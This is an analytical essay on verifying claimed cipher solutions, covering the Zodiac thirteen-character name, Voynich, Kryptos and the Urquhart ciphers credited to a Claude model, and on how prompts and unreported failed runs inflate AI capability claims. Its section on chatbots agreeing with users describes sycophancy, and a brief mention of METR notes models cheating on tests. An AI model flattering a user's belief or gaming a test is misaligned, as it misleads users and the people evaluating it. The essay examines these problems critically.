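Both the length of the 340-character Zodiac message and tests by other people support its solution. In *Unicity distance of the Zodiac-340 cipher*, von zur Gathen (2021) put the unicity distance at no more than 152 characters, less than half the length of the message. The FBI and many other people tested the solution and got similar results.

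### A name in thirteen characters

In April 1970 the Zodiac killer sent the San Francisco Chronicle a letter with the words "My name is" followed by thirteen characters:

A E N ⊕ ⑧ K ⑧ M ⑧ ⊥ N A M

In December 2025 Alex Baber, a self-taught codebreaker from West Virginia, announced that they spell Marvin Merrill. This was an alias of Marvin Margolis, a suspect in the 1947 murder of Elizabeth Short, whom newspapers called the Black Dahlia. Baber called the identification "irrefutable", according to a Los Angeles Times report that Gruber (2025) quotes. Fox News reported that he had used proprietary AI software and his own knowledge of cryptography. An FBI spokesperson declined to comment.

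Baber says that he used AI to generate 71 million names. He discarded 94 percent of them because they didn't belong to real people, then narrowed the rest down in several steps to 184, 35, 14 and finally one. A video that examines the claim, *Zodiac and Black Dahlia SOLVED! By Sherlock or Charlatan?*, explains how he got the name from the cipher. He wrote the first six characters in one row, with a blank at the end, and the other seven backwards below them:

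| Column | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top row | A | E | N | ⊕ | ⑧ | K | – |
| Bottom row | M | A | N | ⊥ | ⑧ | M | ⑧ |

He then put the columns in the order 3457216, which gives N ⊕ ⑧ – E A K in the top row and N ⊥ ⑧ ⑧ A M M in the bottom row. If N stands for M, ⊕ for A, ⑧ for R, E for V, A for I, K for N, ⊥ for E and M for L, the rows read MARVIN and MERRILL.

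Ed Giorgio, Patrick Henry and Rich Wisniewski, all former employees of the National Security Agency, the American codebreaking agency, supported him. They argue mainly that the order of the columns isn't arbitrary. If you leave the first E and the Z out of the name Elizabeth, number the remaining letters L, I, A, B, E, T, H from 1 to 7, and then put the letters in alphabetical order, their numbers are 3457216. A codebreaking textbook that Zodiac could have read describes a similar use of keywords. Giorgio argues that one has to consider the evidence together: a man who was already a suspect, a known type of cipher, and the first name of the woman he is suspected of killing. He also argues that a short cipher can be solved if facts about the case rule out the alternative solutions.

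The supporters are right that a key based on a keyword is more likely to be correct than a random order, but this keyword was easy to find. A nine-letter word gives 36 seven-letter keywords if the solver may drop any two letters, so a list of only 1,000 such words gives 36,000 keywords for 5,040 possible column orders. The video's presenter found many other keywords that give Baber's order. "One girl" and "on a desk" work without dropping any letters, and "Robinson" works without its second O.

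The name itself has the same problem. The cipher's thirteen characters include only eight different ones, so a matching name must repeat an earlier letter in the same five places. For random letters, the chance of this is 1 in 26⁵, or about 1 in 12 million. Allowing all 5,040 column orders raises the chance to about 1 in 2,400. Around 30,000 of Baber's 71 million names should therefore fit, and this estimate is probably low because real names often repeat the same common letters. The presenter had found close to 80,000 names with Baber's own grid.

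One of them is Robert Bennett. If you put the columns in the order 2761543 and let A stand for B, K for O, M for N, ⑧ for E, both E and ⊕ for R, and both N and ⊥ for T, the top row reads ROBERT and the bottom row reads BENNETT. This key gives R and T two characters each, but Zodiac also used several characters for one letter in both of his solved ciphers.

Names can fit even without moving any columns. Cipher Mysteries (2017) gave the examples "Laura Catapult" and "Gary Lyle Large". When a French engineer posted his solution, "My name is KAYE", on a Zodiac forum, the moderator removed it within half an hour. According to Slashdot's *French Engineer Claims He's Solved the Zodiac Killer's Final Code*, the moderator explained that one member alone had found about 100 perfectly matching solutions.

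Most of the outside experts in the video were unconvinced. Schmeh said the solution was indistinguishable from coincidence, and George Lasry saw no value in any solution of such a short text. Satoshi Tomokiyo agreed with the supporters that they had found a chain of very strong coincidences, but he still considered the name one of many possible solutions. He suggested trying the same scheme on Giorgio's name or another relevant name to see how easily such coincidences arise.

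Sources differ on how much Baber's team has published. *Z13 Reality Check* (2026), on the website of Steve Hodel, who proposes a different suspect, said in February that the method and its verification were not public. The video links to a notebook with the supporters' analysis, so at least that part was public when the video came out. The notebook doesn't solve the basic problem that thirteen characters can't single out one name among so many. Even if Margolis committed both sets of crimes, this cipher might not name him.

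### The Voynich manuscript and Kryptos

The Voynich manuscript, a fifteenth-century book in an unknown script, is long enough that a correct solution could be confirmed on many passages. In January 2018 news outlets reported that AI had identified its language as Hebrew. Bradley Hauer and Greg Kondrak, computer scientists at the University of Alberta, had compared the text with samples of 380 languages. They assumed that the writer had left out vowels and put the letters of each word in alphabetical order. Most of the words their program then produced were in a Hebrew dictionary. After correcting some spellings, they used Google Translate to turn the first line into a strange sentence about a woman who makes recommendations to a priest.

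Dictionary words are easier to find when a decipherer can rearrange letters, supply missing vowels or correct spellings. Hauer and Kondrak acknowledged that their result might come from the freedom to rearrange letters. A correct key should turn page after page into connected Hebrew without new corrections, and theirs didn't.

More claims followed, some made with the help of chatbots. In September 2026, PuzzCulture discussed another, made by self-described witches on TikTok, and called it dubious. Such claims often explain a few words or pictures and leave the rest for later, but in a manuscript this long, the best evidence would come from the rest. If someone proposes a key from one page, another person should be able to apply it to a page of their own choice and get a text that makes sense.

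Kryptos K4 has only 97 letters, but its sculptor, Jim Sanborn, knew the plaintext and had published 24 letters of it as clues, including the words BERLIN CLOCK. In 2025 he complained about people who sent him solutions from chatbots and were completely certain of them, though none of the solutions was right. That September, Jarett Kobek and Richard Byrne found the plaintext among Sanborn's papers at the Smithsonian's Archives of American Art.

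The published clues can make a bad solution look good. A chatbot can easily write a 97-letter message with BERLIN CLOCK in the right place, since the clue is widely available online. It can also calculate a 97-letter key that turns the ciphertext into that message, but such a key exists for every 97-letter message. The solution would be convincing only if a much shorter key, or a simple rule, produced both the clues and the remaining 73 letters.

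A codebreaker usually has to supply both the plaintext and the encryption method. The plaintext found in the archive lets anyone who has it reject a wrong solution immediately, but it doesn't show how Sanborn encrypted the message. Someone could still contribute by working out the method.

### When the chatbot agrees

Developers train chatbots partly on people's ratings of their answers, and people tend to like answers that agree with them. Chatbots can therefore learn to agree with their users, some more than others. This is a particular danger in codebreaking, where small adjustments can make almost any idea seem to work.

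A man might believe that a note with thirteen signs contains his great-uncle's name. When the name doesn't fit, he asks a chatbot why. The chatbot suggests that the writer used two rows, which could be written in eight reasonable ways. When the name still doesn't fit, it suggests rearranging the seven columns, and then treating one of the thirteen signs as a null. Each suggestion is sensible, and historical ciphers use all of these techniques, but together they give the man 8 × 5,040 × 13, or about 524,000, ways to try to make the name fit.

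Finally the name appears, and the man asks the chatbot how likely this is to be a coincidence. It may well answer one in a million if it calculates from only the final arrangement, but the chance is closer to one in two when the other arrangements are included. The failed attempts are still in the conversation, but neither the man nor the chatbot has counted them as part of the key. He now has a fluent explanation, an impressive number and what feels like a second opinion, although the chatbot started from his own belief.

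*The Complete Mathematical Proof* (Clausen, 2026), a rival solution to the Zodiac ciphers, lists Anthropic's Claude as research assistant and names Arthur Leigh Allen as the killer. Baber named a different man within about six weeks of Clausen, and also credited AI with helping. One of Clausen's arguments is that three ciphers and the name Lee Allen all have the checksum 6, which the document gives a confidence of 95 percent. A large share of names have the same one-digit checksum, so a match is weak evidence for any one of them. The document doesn't show what Claude wrote during the work, and the mistake may have been Clausen's.

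Chatbot replies can support sceptics too. On a forum about the Voynich manuscript, one user proposed that it was a ritual calendar built from pairs such as active and passive. Another user called this nonsense and posted a ChatGPT reply that described his harsh summary as fair. The reply made good points, including that the theory had not been tested on random symbols. But a chatbot's approval is no better as evidence for the critic than it would have been for the theory, and running the missing test would have been more useful.

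AI agents that write and run programs can help check a proposed decipherment. A search program gives the same score whatever the user hopes to find, and it can run on a shuffled copy of the ciphertext as easily as on the real one. If the shuffled copy also produces a name, the method has too much freedom. The user still has to ask for this comparison, or the agent has to run it unprompted, and someone has to report the result even when it is disappointing.

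### Whether context can establish a short text

Some people would object that the arithmetic is too strict because it ignores context. Historians know who wrote a ciphertext, to whom, and often what the two were discussing, so an expert in the period may recognise a correct solution long before it can be proved mathematically. Shapiro partly agrees, writing that claims which fail his test are "uncertain rather than necessarily false", especially when there is historical or literary context that a formula can't capture.

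Shapiro also gives an example where context makes a short solution convincing. The novel *Pantagruel* appeared under the name Alcofribas Nasier, an anagram of François Rabelais. A 16-letter anagram normally has far too many possible solutions, but if scholars could name only ten French writers capable of writing the book, Shapiro calculates that the chance of an accidental match with one of them would be about 1 in 150 million. He bases this on 4.4 billion arrangements of the letters, but the correct number is 16!/(3! × 2 × 2 × 2), or about 436 billion. The corrected chance is about 1 in 1.5 million, so the match would still be excellent evidence.

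Láng uses the Rohonc Codex, a manuscript in an artificial script whose signs stand for words or parts of words, to argue for expert judgement. No simple formula can confirm a solution to such a text. Before judging the solution proposed by the Hungarian researchers Gábor Tokai and Levente Király, a reader has to learn its vocabulary and accept some odd grammar. Láng finds it convincing because words worked out in one part make other parts readable. The numbers in the text also match those in the Gospels, such as five loaves, two fish and twelve baskets.

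These are good arguments for using context, and they also show when it works. A list of ten possible authors is strong evidence if scholars drew it up without looking at the anagram. The Rohonc solution has to hold across a whole book, so other people can check it in many places where it could fail.

The same reasoning could have worked even for the thirteen Zodiac characters. If detectives had written down ten names of the right length and fixed Baber's grid before anyone tried the cipher, a match would have been a serious lead, because the chance of an accidental one would have been about 1 in 240, or somewhat higher for real names. Instead, the supporters chose some of their conditions after they had the name. In their own analysis, which the video quotes, they test the name with "the assumptions it suggests we should have used all along".

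Choosing context to fit a proposed name gives the solver more free choices, because a different name would have suggested different assumptions. If the name had been Robert Bennett, someone could have searched his life for a murder, a keyword and a connection to California. A historian can still publish a short solution as probable and explain why the context supports it, but needs to say which facts were known before the solver began and which were found afterwards.

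## The Urquhart ciphers: checking the solution against the printed books

Jaff credits Claude Fable 5.1 with solving two Urquhart ciphers, the Cyphral Octastich from *The Jewel* (1652) and the Cyphral Distich from *Logopandecteision* (1653). According to Jaff's solution, the key to each cipher is the book it comes from. A reader can therefore test the solution by counting words in that book, but needs the right pages, and the surviving copies differ.

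### The Cyphral Distich

In *Logopandecteision*, Urquhart mixed a plan for a universal language with complaints about his creditors, and asked "the Supreme Authority" for a judge who would free his estate from them. That authority was the republican government whose army had defeated Charles II at Worcester in 1651, where Urquhart fought for the king. The book ends with 32 petitions he called Proquiritations. In the 1834 edition, the petitions are followed by the 64 numbers of the Distich and a poem that promises honest readers their "own heart's wishes, and the Author's minde".

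Each line of the Distich has 32 numbers, one for each petition. To decode a number, a reader counts that many words into its petition and takes that word's first letter.

The first number in the Distich is 5, and the fifth word of the first petition begins with O. The third word of the second petition gives G, the 27th word of the third gives O, and the 38th word of the fourth gives D. The second line goes back to the first petition, where the 25th word gives M. These are all the numbers and the letters they produce:

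| Petitions | Line 1 | Letters | Line 2 | Letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–8 | 5 3 27 38 32 14 21 8 | O G O D U P H O | 25 15 13 6 11 20 5 1 | M A K E H I M T |
| 9–16 | 66 8 70 39 5 9 12 18 | L D K I N G C H | 2 12 1 20 20 49 20 20 | H E S U P R E M |
| 17–24 | 2 3 56 5 1 7 3 2 | A R L S T H E S | 35 33 4 6 8 35 5 33 | E R U L E R O F |
| 25–32 | 13 19 3 25 9 3 16 6 | E C O N D A N D | 5 5 18 10 3 11 32 42 | T H I S L A N D |

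With spaces added, the first line is "O God uphold King Charls the Second and", and the second completes the prayer with "make him the supreme ruler of this land". The two lines form a rhyming distich, or pair of verse lines.

Jaff mentions one exception. In one of the petitions, the count reaches the right word only if the reader treats the Latin expression *hinc inde* ("on both sides") as a single word; otherwise it reaches the neighbouring word. Even without that letter, the other 63 would leave no doubt about the sentence.

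Readers can also check one small piece of evidence in the numbers without the book. Petition 18 supplies R to both lines, and petitions 30, 31 and 32 supply A, N and D to both. If Urquhart had used the same words again, both lines would have ended in 3 16 6, which would have given away the rhyme. Instead, the second line has a higher number in all four places (3 becomes 33, 3 becomes 11, 16 becomes 32 and 6 becomes 42). He seems to have skipped the word he had already used and chosen a later one. The second number would be higher all four times by chance in about one case in 16, so this is only a minor confirmation.

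The main evidence for the solution is the length of the text. At 3.2 bits of redundancy per letter, the figure used for the unicity distance, 64 letters provide about 205 bits. Trying a billion different rules subtracts 30 bits, and allowing a miscount of one word, in either direction, at any one of the 64 places subtracts another 7. That leaves about 168 bits, so the chance that any of those rules would produce a sensible text by accident is about 1 in 10⁵⁰.

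### How earlier solvers came close

People who saw the Distich online usually saw it without the petitions. In *Revisited*, Schmeh (2019) took the numbers from an 1899 book and asked readers where Urquhart had published them. He suspected a nomenclator, a cipher with some symbols for single letters and others for whole words. Small numbers were much more common than large ones, especially in the Octastich, so he guessed that the small ones stood for letters and the large ones for words.

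The solution explains this pattern differently. Urquhart usually took the first word that began with the letter he needed, and that word comes early when the letter is a common initial. In the first line of the Octastich, the four T's have the numbers 4, 1, 1 and 1, because so many English words begin with T, while the two G's have 25 and 77.

In July 2019 Narga, a reader of Schmeh's blog, tried to solve the Distich as a book cipher but used the wrong text, the Latin one printed below it that begins "Parva peto". When each number picks out a letter of that text, the first eight numbers give ARS TENET, "art holds". The text has 70 letters and the largest number in the Distich is 70, which made the idea more attractive. Another eight numbers gave ARS APERA, but the rest was not Latin. Other readers tried numbering the letters backwards, or adding and subtracting values, but got no further.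 Eight letters that form Latin words are weak evidence when they come from a Latin text, because its letters already occur in the right proportions for Latin.

One earlier solver had found the easy clue that Jaff says earlier solvers missed, Urquhart's remark that no number could serve as well as 32. On 10 August 2019 a reader called Davidsch quoted the remark on Schmeh's blog and gave its page number, 412, where the petitions begin in the 1834 edition. He took it as a hint about arithmetic and went on subtracting values. The model's notes on the Octastich list this blog discussion as a source, but only the log could show whether the model read it before or after solving the Distich.

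### The Cyphral Octastich

The Octastich has 285 numbers by Jaff's count, and its rule uses pages instead of petitions. The first number gives the position of a word on page 1 of *The Jewel*, the second a word on page 2, and so on. Below the Octastich, Urquhart printed a verse in which he tells the reader to add a "Decagram", also "gather'd out of my Exskybalorum". *Ekskybalauron* is the Greek title of *The Jewel*, so the verse nearly identifies the key.

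This is the plaintext, with its length compared to the transcription on Schmeh's blog:

| Line | Plaintext | Letters | Numbers on Schmeh's blog |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Great Lord, mantaine that regal familie | 33 | 33 |
| 2 | Whereof King Charls the Second is the head, | 35 | 27 |
| 3 | And grant that he may beare the supreme sweigh | 38 | 38 |
| 4 | Where English, Scots and Irsh are borne and bred, | 39 | 39 |
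| 5 | And [nine letters] this usurp'd authoritie | 32 | 32 |
| 6 | Reigne in his royal predecessors stead; | 33 | 28 |
| 7 | Let him be our sole Cesar, Artur, Hector, | 31 | 31 |
| 8 | Our emperour, king, monarch and protector. | 34 | 34 |
| Decagram | Amen, so be it. | 10 | 10 |

The form of the solution fits well, since an octastich is a poem of eight lines and the rhymes fall where the lines of numbers end. Readers in 2019 wondered whether a decagram was a weight, a polygon or a ten-letter word. The last ten numbers give ten letters, which fits the third meaning. The odd word "sweigh" also has support from outside the cipher, because Jaff's notes cite a dictionary of older Scots that records "to bear the swey", meaning to hold power, from about 1600.

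Schmeh's transcription omits 13 numbers. A missing number barely affects a frequency count, but in a cipher that depends on position, it shifts every number after it. Eight numbers are missing from line 2, so a reader would look up the first number of line 3 on page 61 instead of page 69. By the Decagram the count is off by 13. Someone who tried the right rule on this transcription would have read one line of English, perhaps part of another, and then nonsense. In 2017 a reader of the ScienceBlogs entry had already noticed that a frequency chart of the ciphers didn't match the numbers on the page, and had asked for a scan of the original.

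The fit is less exact than for the Distich. Jaff reports that 231 of 275 readable positions lead exactly to the expected word, which is also the first word on the page with that initial. The other 44 are off by one to three words. According to the model's notes, these mismatches come from the digital text, because it is unclear how to count hyphenated words, "&" signs and paragraph numbers, and the transcribers left out a Greek phrase. Nine letters make no sense. The 275 readable positions and these nine letters account for 284 numbers, one fewer than the cipher has.

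The matching also shifts by one page from position 159 onwards, so number 159 belongs to page 158, number 160 to page 159, and so on. *The Jewel* has 284 numbered pages and the cipher has 285 numbers, so Urquhart had to use one page twice or leave the last letter without a page. The shift uses page 158 twice and takes the final T of "Amen, so be it" from page 284. If the book were longer, the shift would look like a convenient excuse.

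The 44 inexact positions give the solver a lot of freedom. The 275 readable letters provide 880 bits, and the bits needed to describe that freedom must be subtracted from them. Specifying which 44 positions are off takes about 170 bits. Each can be off by one, two or three words in either direction, which takes another 114 bits to specify, and the place and direction of the page shift take about 9. The total is a little over 290 bits, which leaves nearly 590.

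The solver's freedom to choose accounts for fewer bits because so many positions are exact. If a solver could choose among seven neighbouring words at every position, that freedom would account for about 770 of the 880 bits.

The solution matches 231 of the 275 positions exactly, which is also evidence that the model didn't make up a royalist poem of the right length, as a language model easily could. A random English word begins with the letter needed at a given position only about once in 17 times, so an invented poem would match about 16 positions exactly.

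### The dispute over the 1653 copies

A group called Reticuli Labs soon posted an objection on GitHub, in a folder labelled "distich-refutation" and dated 1 September. On 9 September, Schneier (2026) wrote about the solution on his security blog, in *Claude Fable Solves a Historical Cipher*. The first commenter linked to the objection and wrote, "Not sure what's going on here".

The next commenter, KC, quoted an unsourced passage from Wikipedia. According to this passage, someone had inspected the 1653 book in the British Library and found ornaments, Latin phrases and a closing statement after the last petition, but no cipher. KC couldn't tell who had inspected the book, and nothing in the discussion connects the inspection to Reticuli Labs.

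The cipher's absence is a reasonable objection to Jaff's account. He presented the Distich as a 370-year-old cipher but cited an 1834 edition. If no copy of the 1653 book contained it, a later editor might have made it up, and historians would learn nothing about Urquhart from the prayer. The plaintext would still be correct, since the numbers decode to the same sentence whoever wrote them.

Most people who look up Urquhart's *Logopandecteision* will find the text of the British Library copy, because the free digital version in the Oxford Text Archive is a transcription of it. A person or an AI agent who searches that text for the cipher will find nothing, and could easily conclude that the cipher was never in the book.

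Most of the answer came from someone who posts as kjfriedo and who first told Schmeh about the Distich in 2014, under the name Hans Jahr. In early September, kjfriedo agreed that the British Library copy lacks the Distich, in *AI zrejme rozlúštila 373 rokov starú šifru, otvorila však nový bibliografický problém*, a Slovak note on a Czech technology site. But another 1653 copy, in the National Library of Scotland (shelfmark H.32.a.39), contains all of it. The note cites photographs of that copy in a work by D. P. J. A. Scheers, so others can check this.

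The New Zealand national library also describes its 1653 copy as a variant with a "differently set final gathering", which means that the printer set the type for the last group of leaves differently. This makes it quite believable that only some copies have the Distich. kjfriedo calls the two forms D+ and D−, and leaves open which came first. Aberdeen has another copy of Urquhart's *Logopandecteision*, which James Fraser gave to King's College in 1723. If it contains the Distich, it would be a second source for the text from long before the 1834 edition.

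The Octastich also makes a later forgery unlikely. It follows the pages of the 1652 book, works in nearly the same way as the Distich, and has the same spelling, "Charls". If the editor of the 1834 edition of *The Jewel* had forged the Distich, he would have had to copy the method of a cipher that nobody had solved and that, according to a reader of ScienceBlogs, the edition doesn't include.

### The check against the Glasgow copy

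The model worked out the Octastich using a digital text of Urquhart's *Ekskybalauron*, again from a British Library copy. According to Jaff's notes, this copy has the pages used as the key but lacks the leaves with the Octastich. Nobody had yet compared the solution with a physical book that contained both the Octastich and the key pages.

On 10 September kjfriedo reported such a comparison in the comments on Schneier on Security (2026), using scans of the 1652 copy at the University of Glasgow (Sp Coll Bi2-l.17). The library had confirmed that the leaves with the Octastich were an original part of the volume. kjfriedo counted words for the most doubtful part of the cipher. Positions 149 to 157 again gave CONERTHTO, the nine letters that the model had been unable to read. Position 158 worked as expected, and positions 159 to 161 gave H, I and S with the one-page shift, which completes the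 word "this". The H depends on how one counts a word split between two lines.

The scans show no missing or repeated page number around the shift, so the binding of this copy can't have caused it. It is more likely that Urquhart used page 158 twice, for the T and the H of "this".

This check is useful but covers only 13 of the 285 positions. Nine of them produce the same nonsense as before, which shows that the digital text is accurate there. That doesn't support the rule, because a wrong rule would give the same nonsense from the same words. Only the four letters of "this" support the reading. kjfriedo described a count of all 285 positions as still pending.

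### The nine unread letters

The numbers for the unread letters are 2 1 4 5 56 5 5 2 4. The model tried using other pages, allowing for dropped letters and misprinted numbers, and searching a dictionary, but found no English. According to its notes, eight of the nine letters come from the first word on the page with that initial, as is usual in Urquhart's ciphers. That is weak evidence that the numbers are correct, because most of them are 5 or lower, which leaves at most four earlier words that could share the initial.

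On 16 September an anonymous commenter on Schneier's blog proposed that "Conerth" was a family name, a variant of Cornerth. But that reading would need an explanation for why the family appears in the line, and the commenter gave no source.

CONTRAR TO, which neither Jaff's notes nor the commenters mention, may be a better candidate. *Contrar* is an old Scots form of "contrary", so the poet would be asking that the king may reign in his predecessors' place, contrary to this usurped authority. This reading makes sense and agrees with six of the nine letters. The three that disagree, at positions 152, 154 and 155, are the only ones of the nine whose printed number is 5, so the printer may have garbled this part.

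It is still a guess. Nine letters provide about 29 bits, and the freedom to change any three of them removes about 20. The line would also have one syllable too many. A better test would be to find the first word beginning with T on page 152, with A on page 154 and with R on page 155, and see whether a printer could plausibly have misprinted their numbers as fives. According to the catalogue record of the digital text, the last two leaves of the 1652 edition contain a list of errata, which may correct one of the numbers.

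### Oranchak's verification and the open questions

On 7 November, David Oranchak, one of the three people who solved the Zodiac killer's 340-character message, announced in the same comments a video about both ciphers. In it he goes through the steps for checking the solutions and concludes that they appear to be correct. The video is stronger evidence than an approving comment because Oranchak has long experience with false solutions and shows viewers how to repeat the check.

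Oranchak also asked where the ciphers can be found. He had traced the Distich only to the 1834 edition and the Octastich only to a 1983 study edition. kjfriedo had named older copies of both in the same discussion eight weeks earlier. Oranchak may have missed those comments or wanted better evidence than they gave.

This is what the known copies contain and how far each can serve as a key:

| Book | Does it contain the cipher? | Can it serve as the key? |
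|---|---|---|
| *Logopandecteision*, 1653, British Library | No Distich | Perhaps, if its petitions match those of 1834 |
| *Logopandecteision*, 1653, National Library of Scotland | Distich, according to kjfriedo | Perhaps, for the same reason |
| *Works*, 1834 | Distich but no Octastich | Yes, for the Distich |
| *The Jewel*, 1652, British Library | No Octastich, according to Jaff's notes | Yes, for the Octastich |
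| *The Jewel*, 1652, Glasgow | Octastich, according to kjfriedo | Yes, for the 13 positions checked |
| *The Jewel*, 1983 | Octastich | Only if it marks the page breaks of 1652 |

Only one of the two keys survives in a reprint with different page breaks. The Distich depends on the order and wording of the petitions, which an editor can preserve on pages of any size, so the 1834 edition, *Works of Sir Thomas Urquhart*, can serve as the key. The National Library of Scotland has put that edition online. The Octastich depends on where each page began in 1652. The modern edition of Urquhart's *The jewel* (1983) includes the cipher, but its page numbers don't give the key, because its main sequence has only 252 pages, too few for 285 numbers to have a page each.

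The reports about the Scottish and Glasgow copies still come from kjfriedo alone, apart from Scheers's photographs. A second person should check both copies, ideally someone who hasn't already worked on the ciphers. For the Distich, that person could also apply the rule to the petitions as printed in 1653, since the published checks use the 1834 wording. For the Octastich, someone still needs to list all 285 positions with the page, word and letter in the Glasgow copy. The list would show whether the 44 inexact positions come from the digital text. If most of them become exact when counted on the printed page, the model's explanation was right. If they stay one to three words off, Urquhart or his printer miscounted about once in every six letters. The evidence is strong enough to allow for that many errors, but they would need an explanation.

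## What the person did: prompts, choice of target and failed attempts

Anyone with the 1834 edition can count words in Urquhart's petitions and find the prayer for Charles II. It is harder to check how much help Claude Fable 5.1 had in finding it. Jaff reports "zero interjections", meaning he added nothing while the model was working, but a person can help a model in many other ways.

Before a run, the person chooses the cipher or the list it comes from, supplies any texts, writes the prompt and sets a budget. The budget can limit time, reasoning effort or tokens (the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes). During the run, the person can give hints or stop the model. Afterwards, the person can start again and decides which results to announce.

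Every run involves a person, because somebody has to start it. A workable definition is that a model solved a cipher unaided if nobody told it anything about the method or the key beyond what was already in public descriptions of the cipher. This covers the first prompt, later messages and any notes saved from earlier runs. The choice of cipher, the budget and the failed attempts aren't hints, but readers need to know about them to judge how often the model would succeed.

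A decisive hint can be very small, as the German radio message of November 1918 shows. In the plaintext that prinz published, an English cruiser has arrived at Sevastopol and an Allied squadron will follow on the 26th, which agrees with the log of HMS Canterbury. The key, TRUPPENVERSCHIEBUNG ("movement of troops"), was already known. According to GPT-6 Astra, nobody had read the message because the Germans used this key from 9 December, while the message dates from 27 November. The solver therefore mainly needed to think of trying the key on a message sent twelve days too early, which a program can do in moments.

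The important part was the idea of trying known keys outside their usual dates, which could have come from Astra or from the prompt. Nothing suggests that prinz gave Astra this hint, but prinz published the key and the method without the prompt, the running time or the number of attempts. More than a dozen messages from the same set had no known solution, and prinz doesn't mention whether Astra also tried the others.

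### The account of the Distich run

Jaff's post of 31 August gives more detail, and describes the prompt without quoting it. This is how the post compares with the list of ways to help:

| Possible contribution | What Jaff reports | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the cipher | He asked for an unsolved cipher with one checkable answer, but not one of the very hardest | Whether he or the model picked the Distich |
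| Supplying text | The puzzle consists of 64 numbers | Whether the model found the book by itself |
| Wording the prompt | A goal, encouragement and advice to think creatively | The actual words |
| Giving hints | "Zero interjections" | Whether the first prompt or saved notes contained any |
| Setting the budget | The model used 44 minutes and 176,000 tokens | The limits, the effort setting and what the totals include |
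| Stopping | The model gave up on problems that "wasn't budging" | Whether Jaff also ended any runs |
| Starting again | Months of attempts with other models | The number of attempts, especially with Fable 5.1 |
| Choosing what to announce | Two solved ciphers | Which other ciphers the model tried |

The post gives two versions of the task. According to its opening, Jaff asked the model to solve the Distich, but he later writes that he asked it to solve an unsolved cipher and that it looked over several before finding this one. In *Claude за 44 минуты разгадала шифр, не разгаданный несколько веков*, a report on the Russian news site Vesti, Балакирев (2026) accepted the second version and wrote that Jaff had told the model to choose for itself.

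Both versions could be true. Jaff may have started with the open request and then, after the model chose the Distich, told it to concentrate on that. In that case there were at least two prompts, and he may have counted interjections only from the second. Who chose the cipher matters because a person who picks one from a list may already have a reason to think it solvable.

Even if the model made the final choice, Jaff limited its options with two conditions. He ruled out ciphers that could have many plausible answers, and he steered the model away from those that thousands of people or organisations like the CIA had worked on, such as Kryptos K4. Both conditions are sensible, and the first is why readers can check the result. But they also removed many of the ciphers that the model would probably have failed to solve.

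The post also gives two times, "within a day" and 44 minutes. The day may include the search through other ciphers and the work on the Octastich, for which Jaff gives no separate time or token count. He writes that the model tried a few approaches before it succeeded, and that it noticed the clue "almost immediately". Both can be true if the model found the link to the 32 petitions early and then needed several tries to find the counting rule, but other sequences would fit too.

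The count of 176,000 tokens in 44 minutes probably includes text that the model read, or the work of several copies running at once. It works out to 4,000 tokens a minute, or about 67 a second. If one copy of the model wrote all of them, it hardly paused to open a web page or run a program.

A log can settle questions like this, as in *Fable 5's 38-Minute Kernel, Part II*. Its author had reported that Fable 5 built a working operating system kernel, modelled on Windows NT, in 38 minutes of active work. Maxime Chevalier asked whether the model could write enough tokens in that time, and how often it could have compiled and started the kernel to test it. The author answered both questions from the transcript.

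Jaff quotes the model's closing summary of its work on the Octastich, which contains more clues about how it worked. In the summary, the model reported that a subagent (a second copy of a model that carries out part of a task) had looked for page images in several online libraries. The model also reported updating a file called FAMOUS-CIPHERS-STATUS.md and its memory, which is the notes that an agent saves and can read in later sessions.

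The status file may be harmless, since the model had already solved the Distich by then and could have started the file while looking for a cipher to work on. But Jaff had been trying to get models to solve ciphers for months, so the file or the memory could also contain notes from earlier sessions. An agent that starts with a list of failed methods has an advantage over one that starts from nothing, even if nobody interrupts it.

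The prompt, the log and the files still seem to be unpublished. According to the summary, one of the files lists the page, word and letter for all 285 positions of the Octastich. Publishing it would make kjfriedo's comparison with the Glasgow copy much easier.

### Why the wording matters

Jaff gave the model unusually specific encouragement. He told it to read online about Fable's greatest successes, especially in mathematics, and said that a cipher should be easy by comparison. This contained no information about Urquhart, but it could affect how long an agent keeps trying, and nobody can test that without the words he used.

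Developers and testers of AI models treat prompt wording as important. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June with a prompting guide. *Prompting Claude Fable 5* (2026), a field guide adapted from it, covers what users should delete from their old prompts as well as what they should add. Huntley, in *The future belongs to people who can just do things*, gives an example of emphatic language that helps Anthropic's models but can make GPT-5 perform worse. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, believes that the prompts in its test setup can influence how often a model cheats. None of these sources deals with ciphers, so they support general caution about wording but not an estimate of how much Jaff's wording helped.

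A July forum post, *How to Get a Fable CoT for the Jacobian Conjecture Refutation*, shows how someone can adjust a prompt until a model succeeds. Fable had refuted the Jacobian conjecture, a well-known claim about when polynomial maps have a polynomial inverse, but nobody had published the model's reasoning. In the post, a user describes giving the result to one copy of Fable and asking it to write a spoiler-free guide to finding it. A second copy then followed the guide. The user removed details if the task was too easy and added hints if it was too hard.

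The user disclosed this and published the prompt. Without the prompt, a reader who saw only the second copy's successful run could have mistaken it for an independent discovery.

The same could happen with the Distich. One person might ask a model to solve an unsolved cipher. Another might give it the 64 numbers and suggest reading the pages printed before them. A third might add that Urquhart praised the number 32 and that the book ends with 32 petitions, leaving the model little to do but count words. All three could truthfully report using one prompt and no interjections.

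### Failed attempts and lucky runs

The same prompt can also succeed in one run and fail in the next. A language model usually chooses each token partly at random, so it might open a scan of the right book in one run and spend an hour counting symbol frequencies in another.

Epoch AI, a research group that tests AI models, has measured how well they play the board game *Earthborne Rangers*. Since the release of GPT-6 Astra, the best models have on average played better than the median human, and occasionally as well as the top humans. Someone who published only a model's best game would make a good player look like a top one. Epoch AI's main score is the better of two games that follow eight practice games, but it says so, which lets readers allow for it.

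If a model has a chance p of solving a cipher on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

P = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

With p = 2 percent and k = 50, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64 percent. With 150 attempts, it is about 95 percent. A person who makes 50 attempts and publishes only the one that worked can describe that run accurately and still mislead readers about the model, which would fail 49 times out of 50.

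An honest report of a single attempt also leaves the success rate very uncertain. Using the usual 95 percent interval, one success in one attempt is compatible with any rate from 2.5 to 100 percent, while one success in 50 narrows the range to between about 0.05 and 11 percent. Leaving out the failures makes the model look better and removes data that readers need to estimate its success rate.

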